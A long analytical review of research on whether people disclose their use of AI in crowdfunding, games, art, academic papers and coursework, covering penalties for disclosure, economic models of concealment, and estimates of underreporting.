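*Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI of research on 42,745 campaigns, reports that campaigns that disclosed AI use had 33 per cent fewer backers than those that didn't mention it. Campaigns that took a stand against AI had 29 per cent more backers than those that didn't mention AI use. The consultancy doesn't identify the researchers, so these figures deserve less weight.

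| Study | Projects | Comparison | Result for AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Liang | 35,832 | AI-related and other projects, before and after the rule | 39.8% less money, 23.9% fewer backers |
| *From human hands to machine minds* | 10,682 | With and without a disclosure, after the rule | 67% less money and 49% fewer backers, or 53% and 38% after reweighting |
| Singhal and colleagues | More than 63,000 | Projects launched from 2022 to 2024 | Lower chance of success, mainly through fewer backers |
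| Bai and colleagues | 41,073 | With and without a disclosure, after reweighting | Less funding, with a smaller loss for images than for text |
| OwnYourAI's summary | 42,745 | Disclosing and silent projects | 33% fewer backers, success rate 11.9 points lower |

All five studies found that AI projects did worse. Their findings are not independent, however, because they all use data from one site and many of the same projects probably appear in several of them.

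### Games on Steam

Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, has required developers to disclose AI use since January 2024. In *AI in Games*, a post for the market-data firm Game Oracle, Burton (2025) asked how using AI affects a game's sales. Steam doesn't publish sales figures, so Burton counted the reviews each game received in its first month, a common stand-in for sales in the games industry.

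PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* describes a sample of 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025, of which 17.9 per cent disclosed AI use. After adjusting for the publisher, the developer's experience and the type of game, Burton estimated that games disclosing AI use received about 53 per cent fewer reviews.

Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less* reports that games with a disclosure averaged four reviews in their first month, compared with seven for games without one. Most of these games had hardly any players, so a large percentage gap amounts to only a few reviews. The analysis found no penalty for disclosing AI use among low-quality games. The loss was greatest for established studios, which could expect sales to fall by 40 to 60 per cent.

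The result is a correlation between AI use and reviews. The disclosure rule was in force throughout the period, so Burton could not compare it with an earlier period without the rule. He also studied the use of AI, not its disclosure. If AI art makes a game worse, players may avoid the game without reading the disclosure, and Digital Citizen suspects that many never read it.

Burton calculated that, to explain the gap, a hidden factor would have to multiply the odds of AI use by about 2.7 and also cut reviews by 22 per cent, independently of the publisher and the developer's experience. A shortage of money could plausibly do both, because a studio that can't afford an artist probably can't afford much advertising either.

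Burton also assumed that developers follow the disclosure rule, since breaking it would put their income at risk. But in *Three years of AI on Steam*, the blogger fragwyz used archived store pages to find when disclosures first appeared. Among AI games with significant estimated revenue, 22 per cent had added the disclosure after release, mostly around January 2026, when Steam's owner, Valve, rewrote its policy. Burton therefore probably counted some successful games as AI-free when they had used AI. If so, the comparison exaggerates how much using AI hurts sales, though it may still be a fair guide to how games with a disclosure sell.

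### How much of the loss comes from disclosure?

A creator deciding whether to disclose AI use needs to know how much money the disclosure itself will cost. Backers who dislike the artwork will do so whether or not the creator admits that AI made it, so the creator can't recover the money lost for that reason by staying silent.

Difference-in-differences removes lasting differences between AI projects and others, but not the effect of changes in the kinds of project in each group. Before the rule, a project entered Wang and Liang's AI group only if its creator had chosen to mention AI, perhaps as a selling point. A project whose designer quietly used an image generator went into the comparison group. After the rule, the designer of a similar project had to disclose that use, which would almost certainly have put the project in the AI group. Some of the fall in funding may come from this change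 in the AI group.

Concealment could also bias the estimated loss in either direction. Wang and Liang argue that creators who hid their AI use would make the estimate too small, because their projects would weaken the contrast between the groups. That is reasonable if creators who hide AI use are much like those who disclose it. But if the most skilled creators are the best at hiding it, those who disclose will be less skilled on average, and the estimate will be too large.

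Studies that compare disclosing and silent projects after the rule have a simpler problem, because creators choose whether to use AI and whether to admit it. A designer who can't afford an illustrator may use AI, and may also have no money for a good video. That project would probably raise less than a better-funded one even if no backer read the disclosure. Reweighting can correct for whether a project has a video but not for how good the video is. The American study also tried to isolate the effect of AI by using how common AI projects were in the same month, category and state. But a category with many AI projects may attract less money for other reasons.

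Backers may also have grown more hostile to AI. The comparison group accounts for a general decline in crowdfunding but not for this change. Kickstarter introduced its rule after a year of debate about artists' consent and livelihoods, which may have put backers off AI projects. The year of parallel trends before the rule makes a gradual change in taste less likely, but it can't rule out a change that began around the same time as the rule. Comparing AI projects on a crowdfunding site without such a rule would help, but Wang and Liang did not do this.

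The losses on Kickstarter are far larger than the average fall of 6.2 per cent that Raj and colleagues found when readers rated identical writing. Both findings could be right, because backers choose among many projects and a slight dislike may send them to another one. Still, some of the difference probably comes from the projects themselves. Disclosure probably does cost creators money, since the experiments show that people react to it when nothing else differs. But none of the percentages reliably estimates what a particular creator would gain by staying silent.

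### What a randomised field experiment would add

In a randomised field experiment, Kickstarter could show the "Use of AI" section at the top of a live project's page to half its visitors and at the bottom to the rest, then compare pledges. Unlike the existing Kickstarter studies, this would hold the creator, the artwork and the date constant. Hiding the section from half the visitors would measure its full effect on pledges, but it would deny them information that Kickstarter has promised to backers.

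Visitors can see how much a project has already raised, which could distort the experiment. If the prominent disclosure discouraged some people, the lower total might put off visitors in the other group too, and the measured effect would be too small. Researchers could avoid this by assigning each project a single version, but they would need many more projects.

No published experiment appears to have randomised an AI disclosure on a live page where people were spending their own money. Santa Clara University describes research by Johnathan Cromwell of the University of San Francisco that partly fills this gap. Cromwell tested how people react to learning that AI was involved in a product, using online experiments with real, human-made Kickstarter products and field experiments with Reddit advertisements. Advertisements can reach people who are not thinking about a study, but clicking on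 one is free. Signing up was also free in the newsletter experiment by Adena and colleagues.

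## What people infer when there is no label

A creator who hides AI use gains only if the audience assumes the unlabelled work is human-made, or at least gives it the benefit of the doubt. In 1981, two economists separately explained why withholding information should normally fail. An audience that knows a seller could have disclosed something will assume the worst, so every seller discloses. This argument, called unravelling, breaks down for AI use because honest labels on some work make unlabelled work look more likely to be human-made.

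### Why silence should not pay

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling closed boxes of apples. Shoppers can see that a box holds no more than 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say as much or as little as he likes but may not lie.

A box labelled "at least six apples" must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label must be empty. Shoppers pay only for the smallest number that fits the label, so the seller does best to print the true number.

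*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can show or withhold each one. The salesman can always show everything, so he never has to accept a lower opinion of the product than the full data justify. No product is therefore underrated. Buyers who judge correctly on average cannot overrate some products without underrating others, so no product is overrated either, and the salesman gains nothing by hiding data. Milgrom calls the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism".

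If this held for AI use, a ban on false claims would be enough and nobody would need a labelling law.

### Where the argument breaks

Where audiences prefer human work, makers who used no AI have reason to say so. Grossman's shoppers can check a seller's claim by opening the box and counting, but buyers usually can't check an illustrator's claim of "no AI used", and a rival who used an image generator can write the same words. Grossman excludes claims that can't be verified from his argument, giving the example of a seller who says that a product will "make the buyer happy". Most makers can't prove that their work is human-made, though some can.

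Milgrom's result also requires buyers to notice when the seller is withholding information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers keep quiet about information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the company earns. One of his answers is that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast at all, so a manager with a bad forecast can pass for one who has none. Similarly, a maker who used AI and says nothing can pass for one who didn't use it.

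Limited attention weakens the argument further. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer expects this and doesn't assume the worst about everything left out. A crowdfunding page that describes the artwork, price and delivery date but not the software used to make the art may look ordinary.

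The proof now fails at its first step because human makers can't show their evidence. Audiences can therefore underrate them, which leaves room to overrate hidden AI work.

Each honest AI disclosure also makes the remaining unlabelled work look more human, because the people who disclose are the ones who used AI. Labels on boxes have the opposite effect. Sellers with full boxes are the keenest to label them, which leaves the emptier boxes unlabelled and makes a missing label look worse.

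### How much hiding gains

In an invented example, half of 1,000 illustrations are made with AI. If makers label 20 per cent of the AI ones, 900 illustrations have no label and 400 of those are AI-made, so an unlabelled illustration has a 44 per cent chance of being AI-made. If makers label 80 per cent, the chance falls to 17 per cent, because only 100 of the 600 unlabelled illustrations are AI-made.

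This example assumes that AI makes half of all illustrations, that buyers value an illustration 30 points less if they know AI made it, and that they mark down an unlabelled one in proportion to the chance that AI made it. If 20 per cent of AI-made illustrations are labelled, an unlabelled one has a 44 per cent chance of being AI-made and loses about 13 points. An AI user therefore gains about 17 points by not labelling. If 80 per cent are labelled, an unlabelled one loses only 5 points, so not labelling gains 25.

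| Share of AI work labelled | Chance that an unlabelled work is AI-made | Points an AI user gains by hiding | Points a human maker loses to suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 15 | 15 |
| 20% | 44% | 17 | 13 |
| 50% | 33% | 20 | 10 |
| 80% | 17% | 25 | 5 |
| 95% | 5% | 29 | 1 |

The more other people label their AI use, the more each person who hides it gains. In this example, the gain comes entirely from human makers. With 20 per cent labelling, 400 works with hidden AI use gain about 17 points each and 500 human works lose about 13 each, so each total is roughly 6,700 points. With 80 per cent labelling, the total falls to 2,500. More labelling therefore helps human makers and the audience as a whole, even though each remaining evader gains more. The danger is that the remaining evaders may be the people with the most to hide.

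The result also depends on how common AI use is. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) includes a model in which a sender may or may not have something to report. The more likely it is that the sender does, the more silence suggests concealment. If 90 per cent of the illustrations used AI and makers labelled 20 per cent of those, an unlabelled one would have an 88 per cent chance of being AI-made. An illustrator who hid AI use would then gain less than 4 points, while one who used no AI would lose 26.

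### Why compliance can stall

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, applies the same logic to economists deciding whether to admit using AI in a paper. A sole author who stays silent avoids a stigma of *s*(1 − *r*), where *s* is the full loss of reputation from being known to have used AI and *r* is the probability readers assign to AI use when a paper doesn't mention it. If *s* is 30 points and *r* is 44 per cent, this gives the same 17 points.

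Fourie adds a personal burden of keeping quiet, which could come from the author's own honesty or from what a journal expects. An author discloses when that burden is greater than the stigma they would avoid by keeping quiet.

This explains how honest and silent makers can coexist. Suppose AI users would personally lose between 0 and 40 points by staying silent, spread evenly across that range. If 80 per cent of them labelled their work, that group would include people who would lose as little as 8 points by staying silent. Silence would gain them 25, so many would stop labelling. If only 20 per cent labelled, silence would gain about 17 points, and everyone who would personally lose more than that would do better to label. The split is stable when half of them label, because silence then gains 20 points and half of the AI users would personally lose more than 20.

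The outcome is an equilibrium, but not a truthful one. If a campaign persuaded some AI users to label their work, the reward for silence would rise and others would stop labeling, so the campaign would achieve less than it first seemed to.

There is little direct evidence that authors reason this way. Fourie's model predicts that teams will disclose more often than lone authors, because "we used AI" doesn't reveal which author used it. In 16,300 economics working papers issued since the start of 2023, lone authors disclosed more often than teams. The difference disappeared when Fourie compared papers by the same economist. Neither result fits the simple prediction, although a large team is also more likely to include someone who objects to disclosing.

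### Do audiences become suspicious?

The calculation assumes that audiences are right on average about how much AI work goes unlabelled. In practice they have to guess, and they can be too trusting or too suspicious.

Some experiments on the disclosure penalty hint that people suspect undisclosed AI use. When Todasco and Cesare's readers guessed how long an unlabelled story had taken to write, the typical guess fell about midway between those for the human writer and for Claude, as one would expect if readers thought either author equally likely. In the emoji experiment, people also slightly distrusted workers who claimed to have used no AI.

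Readers can also suspect AI use when an author has none to disclose. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studies Amazon reviews in which readers suspect AI without any label to prompt them. It cites earlier research on the "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written content less when they believe it is mixed with human work. On Amazon, readers can suspect any title, and its author usually can't prove them wrong. An honest novelist can therefore lose readers' trust because other authors don't disclose their AI use, as in the last column of the table.

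If the penalty depends on the mixture, assuming a fixed loss of 30 points is also too simple. The loss might shrink in a market where everyone assumed that AI had helped with everything.

### When labels make silence more convincing

Labels elsewhere on a site can change how people interpret a post without one. Testing this requires a group that sees no labels, which Höltervennhoff and colleagues included in their experiment with true and false posts. Another group saw a label on every AI-generated image. In the remaining group, a third of the images were either photographs labelled as AI-generated or AI images with no label.

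People in the groups with labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, but labels made no detectable difference to belief in true claims with such images. Labeling AI images therefore slightly helps people who spread false claims using real photographs out of context.

The researchers suggest two explanations. People may assume that the platform has checked every post and that unlabelled ones have passed. Earlier research found this "implied truth effect" with fact-checkers' warnings. Alternatively, labels may draw attention to AI and make people less alert to older kinds of deception.

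In the group with correct labels, 67 per cent said afterwards that they had noticed AI images without a label, although there were none. The researchers acknowledge that the question may have prompted this answer. But if people did believe that the system had missed some images, they relied on the labels anyway.

The effect may be weaker in an ordinary feed, because the researchers told participants in the labelled groups that the platform had a system for labelling images that might be AI-generated. Many social media users don't know about such systems or don't think about them. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect on unlabelled news headlines, so it may also depend on whether the content is an image or text.

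*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) raises a similar concern about text. If labels make people doubt AI text, they may also make people too trusting of inaccurate text that they assume a person wrote. The study gave one article to a representative sample of UK adults and labelled it as AI-generated for half of them, but comparing a labelled article with an unlabelled copy can't show whether this happens.

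The same limit applies to the 433-person experiment in which a label made true science posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. According to the press release *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), the researchers, Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang, used GPT-4 to write posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network, from material on an official rumour-debunking site.

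People with a negative view of AI marked down labelled true posts even more than other people did. They gave labelled false posts a smaller boost, but still a boost. False posts in this experiment were therefore more convincing with a label than without one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if readers simply penalised AI, and it suggests that some readers treat a machine's account of science as authoritative.

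Lin and Zhang propose adding a statement that nobody has independently verified the information. That might reduce the false authority of a labelled post, but it could also make an unlabelled post look verified.

The larger the share of fakes that labels catch, the more a missing label should reassure people. Suppose one in ten realistic videos in a feed is a deepfake, and the platform labels 33 per cent of them, the rate that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in their audit. A viewer who sees no label should lower the chance that a video is a deepfake from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent. LeeYouk also concludes from the audit that a missing label is not enough to rule out AI.

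### What happened on an art platform

*Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies a digital art platform where buyers preferred human-made work but couldn't reliably identify it. The platform first required artists to disclose AI use, then later began reading files' metadata and adding labels automatically. The paper compares behaviour just before and just after each change.

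The disclosure rule reduced evasion at first. After automatic labelling began, evasion rose again as artists adapted to predictable detection rules. Over the same period, unlabelled works gained engagement and sales. Du and colleagues conclude that automatic labels made the absence of a label a more valuable signal.

Automatic checks seem to have changed both the risk and the reward of hiding AI use. Under the disclosure rule alone, an artist who kept quiet couldn't be sure how the platform might find out. With the checks, artists knew what test they faced, and those who expected to pass had less to fear. Buyers who saw the platform labelling AI work also had more reason to trust unlabelled work. Passing therefore brought in more money, as we would expect from the table when labelling becomes more common.

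This is the closest evidence so far that the benefit of not disclosing AI use grows when labelling improves, because people were spending money and artists were choosing whether to comply. But the paper is an early-stage report on a single platform, and its before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effect of the new rule from other changes at the time, such as in the quality of image generators. Evasion is also hard to measure because it requires identifying work whose makers have tried to hide their use of AI.

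Some of the rise in sales presumably went to artists who had used no AI, and helping buyers find their work is one purpose of labelling. But artists who evaded the label would have gained too, and buyers couldn't tell from an unlabelled picture which kind of artist they were paying.

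## How much AI use goes unreported, and why

Nobody can count hidden AI use directly, because someone who conceals it looks the same as someone who never used AI. Researchers therefore estimate total use and compare it with disclosed use, and the gap is underreporting. They estimate use by running detectors over published text, asking survey questions that make honesty easier, or reading the logs of AI tools, but all three methods can give misleading results.

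### Journal articles and the limits of detectors

The widest recorded gap between AI use and disclosure is in academic journals. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that 3,556 of 5,114 leading journals required authors to disclose AI use. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76 disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43 per cent by the first quarter of 2025, but the estimated rate of AI content was about 40 times as high.

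The 40-to-1 ratio is a rough guide at best. It compares a statistical estimate for a whole body of papers with a count of individual papers. He and Bu also can't tell whether AI polished an author's sentences or wrote them. They searched only the methods and acknowledgements sections, so they could have missed disclosures in journals that ask for the statement just before the references, in a cover letter or in the submission system.

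Researchers' own reports suggest a smaller gap between AI use and disclosure. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) cites a Springer Nature survey in which researchers did not disclose about half of their language model use. Among doctoral students and other early-career researchers, the share was more than three quarters. These figures are probably too low, since some people who hide AI use from readers will also hide it from a survey.

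AI detectors flag some human writing and miss some AI writing. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2 per cent of articles in JAMA Network Open as of March 2025, though few authors had disclosed AI use as the journal's policy asks. Before chatbots became popular, the detector had flagged up to 2.2 per cent of articles a month, and most of those were presumably false alarms. It also flagged only 40 per cent of the papers whose authors said they had used a language model. Some of those authors may have used it to change only a few words, but the detector still overlooked much real use.

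### Economics working papers

Economists usually circulate a working paper before a journal publishes the final version. Fourie's collection of 56,585 working-paper records runs to October 2026, so it gives a more current picture. The share of papers that disclosed AI use rose from 0.45 per cent in the first half of 2023 to 11 per cent in the first half of 2026, and to 21 per cent from July to October 2026.

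Fourie also ran a detector over the introduction and part of the main text. Among papers since 2023 with AI-like prose, only about one in eight disclosed any AI use. The detector and the disclosures mostly pick up different uses of AI, so this low rate alone doesn't show that researchers were hiding something. Of the disclosures that Fourie could classify, about four in five mention work such as coding, data preparation or analysis, which leaves no trace in an introduction. Only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use had AI-like prose.

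The detector measures only how closely prose resembles AI text, so an economist who has AI clean the data and discloses it will look to the detector like a purely human author. Another who has a chatbot smooth the introduction will trigger it, but may not think the help worth mentioning. Some flags will also be wrong, because human prose can resemble AI text. The figures can understate concealment too, since an economist who let AI write all the code and didn't disclose it would be missed by both measures.

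### When the form asks the question

Disclosure rates depend heavily on what prompts authors to make a statement. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) reports that 7.0 per cent of sampled engineering articles published by Elsevier in 2025 disclosed AI help with the text, compared with 1.4 per cent at IEEE and none at the American Chemical Society. Elsevier asks for a separate declaration in the manuscript, and this request probably explains most of the difference, since Elsevier's authors are unlikely to use AI five times as often as IEEE's.

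In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found AI-use disclosures in 40 per cent of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference, and in 64 per cent of submissions to ICLR 2026. Leysen and colleagues read the compulsory AI-use sections of 160 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2027 and found none in which the authors reported using no AI.

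| Papers | How authors disclose | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles, early 2025 (He and Bu) | Under each journal's policy, if it has one | 0.43% |
| Engineering articles at IEEE, 2025 | In the article | 1.4% |
| Engineering articles at Elsevier, 2025 | In a separate declaration | 7.0% |
| Economics working papers, July to October 2026 (Fourie) | Mostly by choice | 21% |
| EMNLP 2025 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Under the conference's policy | 40% |
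| ICLR 2026 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | In the paper and on a form, at the risk of rejection | 64% |
| ICLR 2027 sample (Leysen and colleagues) | In a compulsory section | 100% |

The rows differ in field and date, and AI use was growing throughout, so the table can't isolate the effect of the question. But when the section is compulsory, an author who wants to hide AI use has to write something false, and many people who would happily leave their AI use unmentioned may be unwilling to do that.

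Authors can complete a compulsory disclosure section and still underreport their AI use. In 61 of the 160 papers, the authors reported nothing beyond help with the text and similar tasks, such as translation or literature search. Some statements were vague. Leysen and colleagues point out that "assist with writing this paper" could mean correcting commas or producing the argument.

### Newspapers, students and workers

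*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that a detector flagged about 9 per cent of 186,000 online articles from the summer of 2025 as partly or fully AI-generated. Researchers read 200 of the flagged articles and found that in 96.5 per cent the author had not disclosed any AI use, and in 94 per cent neither had the publisher. Human-written articles flagged by mistake count here as failures to disclose, but such mistakes would have to be very common to change the conclusion that most AI use went undisclosed.

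Detectors are less useful for measuring AI use among students, who often use AI to understand a topic without submitting any text it wrote. Researchers can ask students directly, but many won't admit to using it. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, therefore asked 338 university students about their classmates as well as themselves. About 60 per cent said they used AI, but the group estimated that about 90 per cent of their classmates did.

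If the students were right about their classmates, a third of AI users denied using it. But they may have overestimated other people's use, as KQED, a Californian broadcaster, notes. A student who sees chatbots open on a few laptops in the library may assume that everyone uses them.

A list experiment estimates how many students have cheated without asking them to guess about others or individually admit to it. Half of the students, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I have missed a lecture", and say only how many are true of them. The rest see the same four plus "I have used a chatbot to cheat". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30 per cent have cheated with a chatbot. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates and estimated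 almost three times as much AI cheating as students admitted when asked directly.

Indirect questions still miss anything that respondents don't regard as misuse. Kapoor, writing for the University of California, describes a spring 2024 survey of more than 95,000 American students, in which at least 9 per cent of those who used AI had cheated with it. Igor Chirikov, who led the research, calls the figure conservative because it counts only uses that students recognised as against the rules. The data are also more than two years old.

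In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers gave some students ChatGPT accounts and permission to use them. This raised AI use by 66 percentage points according to usage logs and 61 according to the students, so most were honest about using it. But they underreported using it to draft and edit text, the kind of help that looks most like having somebody else do the work.

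*Evaluating AI-Powered Learning Assistants in Engineering Higher Education* (2025) warns that logs also miss some AI use, since a university's records of its own chatbot don't capture students' use of outside tools. Still, logs don't always contradict surveys. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that students' survey answers at one American college broadly matched usage logs from Claude and ChatGPT, though the logs came from other groups of users.

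Freelancers have more reason to worry about what a client thinks than students do about an anonymous survey. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that 79 per cent of the freelancers they studied used AI, and that the most common approach was to disclose it only if the client asked. FIU News' *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* cites a 2025 survey that found nearly half of employees concealed their use of AI tools.

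### Reasons for silence

People most readily say they hide their AI use because they fear being judged. In the interviews for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), most of the 19 computing students said they hid it from classmates and instructors, and one switched browser tabs when a professor came near. Eight were comfortable telling close friends or people who already used AI openly. The students felt guilty about hiding their use but still didn't disclose it. Other people fear losing credit for their own work. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would admit to using AI only if they could explain "the limited extent to which it was used".

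Many people don't know which uses of AI they need to disclose. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences, but none of the four major societies in the field specified what details to give. Researchers also disagree. When 109 of them rated how necessary it was to disclose 21 uses of AI, from 1 (unnecessary) to 5 (always necessary), the average was 2.95. They thought disclosure was usually necessary for generating synthetic data and rarely for improving a paper's readability. Yet authors most often disclosed polishing text and editing code. These are the least embarrassing uses, though they may also be the most common.

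Somebody who knows the threshold may honestly believe that their own use falls below it. Many of the freelancers thought brainstorming with AI was minor, while clients always considered generating ideas a major use. Freelancers also thought using AI for emails was minor, but clients considered it major if the emails went to customers. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, describes how a scholar could reach the same conclusion as the freelancers. Someone who developed an argument in conversation with a chatbot and later rewrote every sentence may remember the chatbot as scaffolding. Their use seems smaller still when they compare themselves with people who paste in whole chapters. Loi's account is reasoning rather than data, but it fits what the freelancers said.

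Some freelancers saw nothing to disclose because they thought the client already knew. Nearly two thirds believed clients could spot AI use most of the time, and one took a client's silence as "a silent 'yes'". Clients rated their own ability to recognise it at only 3.1 out of 5. Freelancers also tended to volunteer that they had used AI when a client's policy encouraged it, whereas clients most wanted to know when their policy discouraged or banned it.

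People may also not disclose AI use because others don't. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) suggests that writers who rarely see disclosures will think them unnecessary, while common disclosure may encourage them to disclose too. The market for illustrations had the opposite incentive, since each additional label made silence more profitable. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people are selling their work or trying to fit in with colleagues.

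Forgetting is the hardest reason to measure, because people can't report what they have forgotten. Elsevier's declaration and ICLR's compulsory section remind authors to disclose as well as pressuring them, so their higher disclosure rates may come partly from people who would otherwise have forgotten.

### Coauthors and shared blame

Fourie's model predicts that teams disclose more than lone authors, because a disclosure that names nobody divides the stigma among the whole team. By staying silent, a lone author avoids a stigma of *s*(1 − *r*), but each member of a team of *n* authors avoids only *s*(1 − *r*)/*n*.

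If silence saves a lone author 17 points, as in the earlier example, it saves each of three coauthors fewer than 6. Suppose that hiding AI use would burden an author's conscience by 10 points. That author would stay silent when writing alone but disclose when writing with two others. This holds only if the burden stays at 10 points for every coauthor. If each one instead assumes that somebody else will handle the disclosure statement, the burden shrinks too, and the team has no special reason to be honest.

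Teams were no more likely to disclose AI use than lone authors, so the data don't support the prediction. Papers with and without disclosures both had a median of three authors. Each author also doesn't seem to have an independent chance of prompting a disclosure. If that chance were 10 per cent, a team of three would disclose 27 per cent of the time, but the actual rate rises far more slowly with team size.

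One possible explanation is that a single coauthor can block a disclosure statement. If each author independently has a 20 per cent chance of objecting, a lone author would be willing to disclose 80 per cent of the time, but a team of three would all agree only 51 per cent of the time. This could cancel the benefit of sharing the stigma. Fourie's data can't confirm this explanation, and most of the information on disclosure comes from about four of the 24 series of papers.

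### What makers do when they expect a label

A label may also change the work itself. In *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* (Information Systems Research), Jussupow and colleagues asked design students to make two images about beauty with an AI image generator. The students were to assume that viewers of the first image wouldn't know about the AI and that viewers of the second would. The researchers then interviewed the students and coded their goals.

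| What students tried to do | Students expecting no disclosure | Students expecting disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the details realistic | 12 | 1 |
| Avoid visible AI errors | 10 | 0 |
| Make it look human-made | 11 | 4 |
| Go beyond realism | 3 | 16 |
| Use AI as an art form | 5 | 14 |

Students hid the signs of AI in their images when they thought nobody would know they had used it, and made those signs prominent when they expected its use to be disclosed. Everyone made the images in the same order, however, so some of the change may have come from practice or from wanting to try something new.

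In the second experiment in Rhine-Main Universities' *When Transparency Changes Creativity* (2026), the researchers randomly told 118 professional designers whether the judges of their image would learn that they had used AI, and whether those judges would be laypeople or people experienced with image generators. Designers who expected lay judges to know did less of the creative work themselves than those who expected lay judges not to know. Their prompts were 31.9 per cent shorter and they reported 13.9 per cent less effort. The researchers analysed some of the designers' prompts and found that only one of 23 who expected lay judges to know built the image mainly on their own idea, compared with seven of 24 who expected them not to know. With expert judges, the differences were small and not statistically significant.

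Lay judges found the images whose makers expected a label more original but less appealing, whether or not the judges saw a label. Labeling images to inform viewers of how much AI contributed may therefore increase AI's contribution.

The researchers think designers withdrew because they feared viewers wouldn't recognise their contribution. Designers who expected lay judges to know about the AI did predict that those judges would credit them with less effort, by about one point out of seven. But they answered after finishing the image, so some may have predicted less credit because they had done less. The researchers had also predicted that designers would expect a label to make their image seem less creative, but the data did not support that.

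The results of the two experiments suggest that makers who plan not to disclose their AI use will work harder to make the output look human, which makes the AI use harder to detect. Neither experiment measures underreporting, because the researchers decided what viewers would learn and the designers couldn't hide anything.

### Does the penalty cause the silence?

Low disclosure often occurs alongside a penalty for disclosing, but this doesn't show that the penalty causes it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) cite findings that only 1.5 per cent of medical manuscripts disclose AI use and that revealing it lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points out of five. They call this a direct incentive against disclosure, which it is, but the rate would be just as low if most authors had never read the disclosure policy.

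*Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026) found that students who worried more about evaluation were less willing to disclose. Causation could also run the other way, because a student who is already hiding AI use has more to worry about.

Only an experiment that varies the threat of judgement can settle the direction of causation. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment on an online labour platform that randomly varied whether evaluators could see how much workers relied on AI. When evaluators could see this, workers relied on AI less and performed worse. Fear of judgement therefore changes what people do, but these workers had no opportunity to use AI and deny it. Niszczota and Grützner acknowledge a similar limit in their emoji experiment, where workers who reported their own AI use had to give a number and couldn't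 say nothing.

Reports of AI use may also depend on rewards. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), 13 of 208 people admitted using a tool such as ChatGPT to write descriptions. When the researchers then offered a dollar for correctly predicting whether a detector would flag any of the descriptions, 29 expected a flag. The difference is weak evidence of concealment, because the second question was about the detector's verdict, and someone with a stiff writing style might honestly expect a flag. Of the 29, 13 had never pasted any text, though they could have retyped it from a chatbot.

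The penalty for disclosing AI use can't fully explain why it goes unreported. Elsevier and IEEE authors presumably face similar readers, yet they disclose at very different rates. ICLR's compulsory disclosure section made AI use more visible to reviewers, and every sampled paper still reported some. The section may also have reduced the stigma, because every author had to fill it in. Fear probably explains some of the underreporting, but in academic publishing, not being asked directly seems to matter at least as much.

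A conference could test whether fear of being penalised by reviewers keeps some authors from disclosing AI use. It could tell a random half of its authors that reviewers will see their AI statements only after scoring the papers, and the other half that reviewers will see them from the start. If authors also agreed to share their AI tool logs, the organisers could compare what each group disclosed with how it had used AI. Fuller disclosure in the first group would show that this fear had kept some authors quiet.

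## When a creator's best choice is to tell the truth

A creator who cares only about the consequences will disclose AI use when the loss from disclosing is no greater than the chance of getting caught times the total loss if caught. Suppose an illustrator would lose $300 in sales by admitting that AI made a picture, and the platform catches one in five people who hide it. She will disclose only if getting caught would cost her at least $1,500 in total.

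The $1,500 includes the original $300, because buyers who dislike AI art will still dislike it when they hear about it from somebody else. The other $1,200 has to come from the platform's sanction and buyers' annoyance at being deceived. If the platform caught three in five cases, these extra losses would need to total only $200.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, applied this condition to people who can report their own harmful acts, such as a factory owner who has spilled a chemical. An authority inspects some of the people who report nothing and punishes the offenders it finds. Anyone who confesses pays a smaller but certain fine. If one offender in ten gets caught and the fine is $1,000, every offender who weighs the odds correctly will confess when the fine for confessing is slightly less than $100. The authority also saves money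 because it doesn't have to inspect the people who confessed.

Unlike the penalty for confessing to a spill, which the authority sets, the loss from admitting AI use depends on the audience. The illustrator loses $300 by disclosing even if the platform imposes no penalty. The platform then has to catch more people who hide their AI use, punish them more harshly or find some way to reduce the loss from disclosing.

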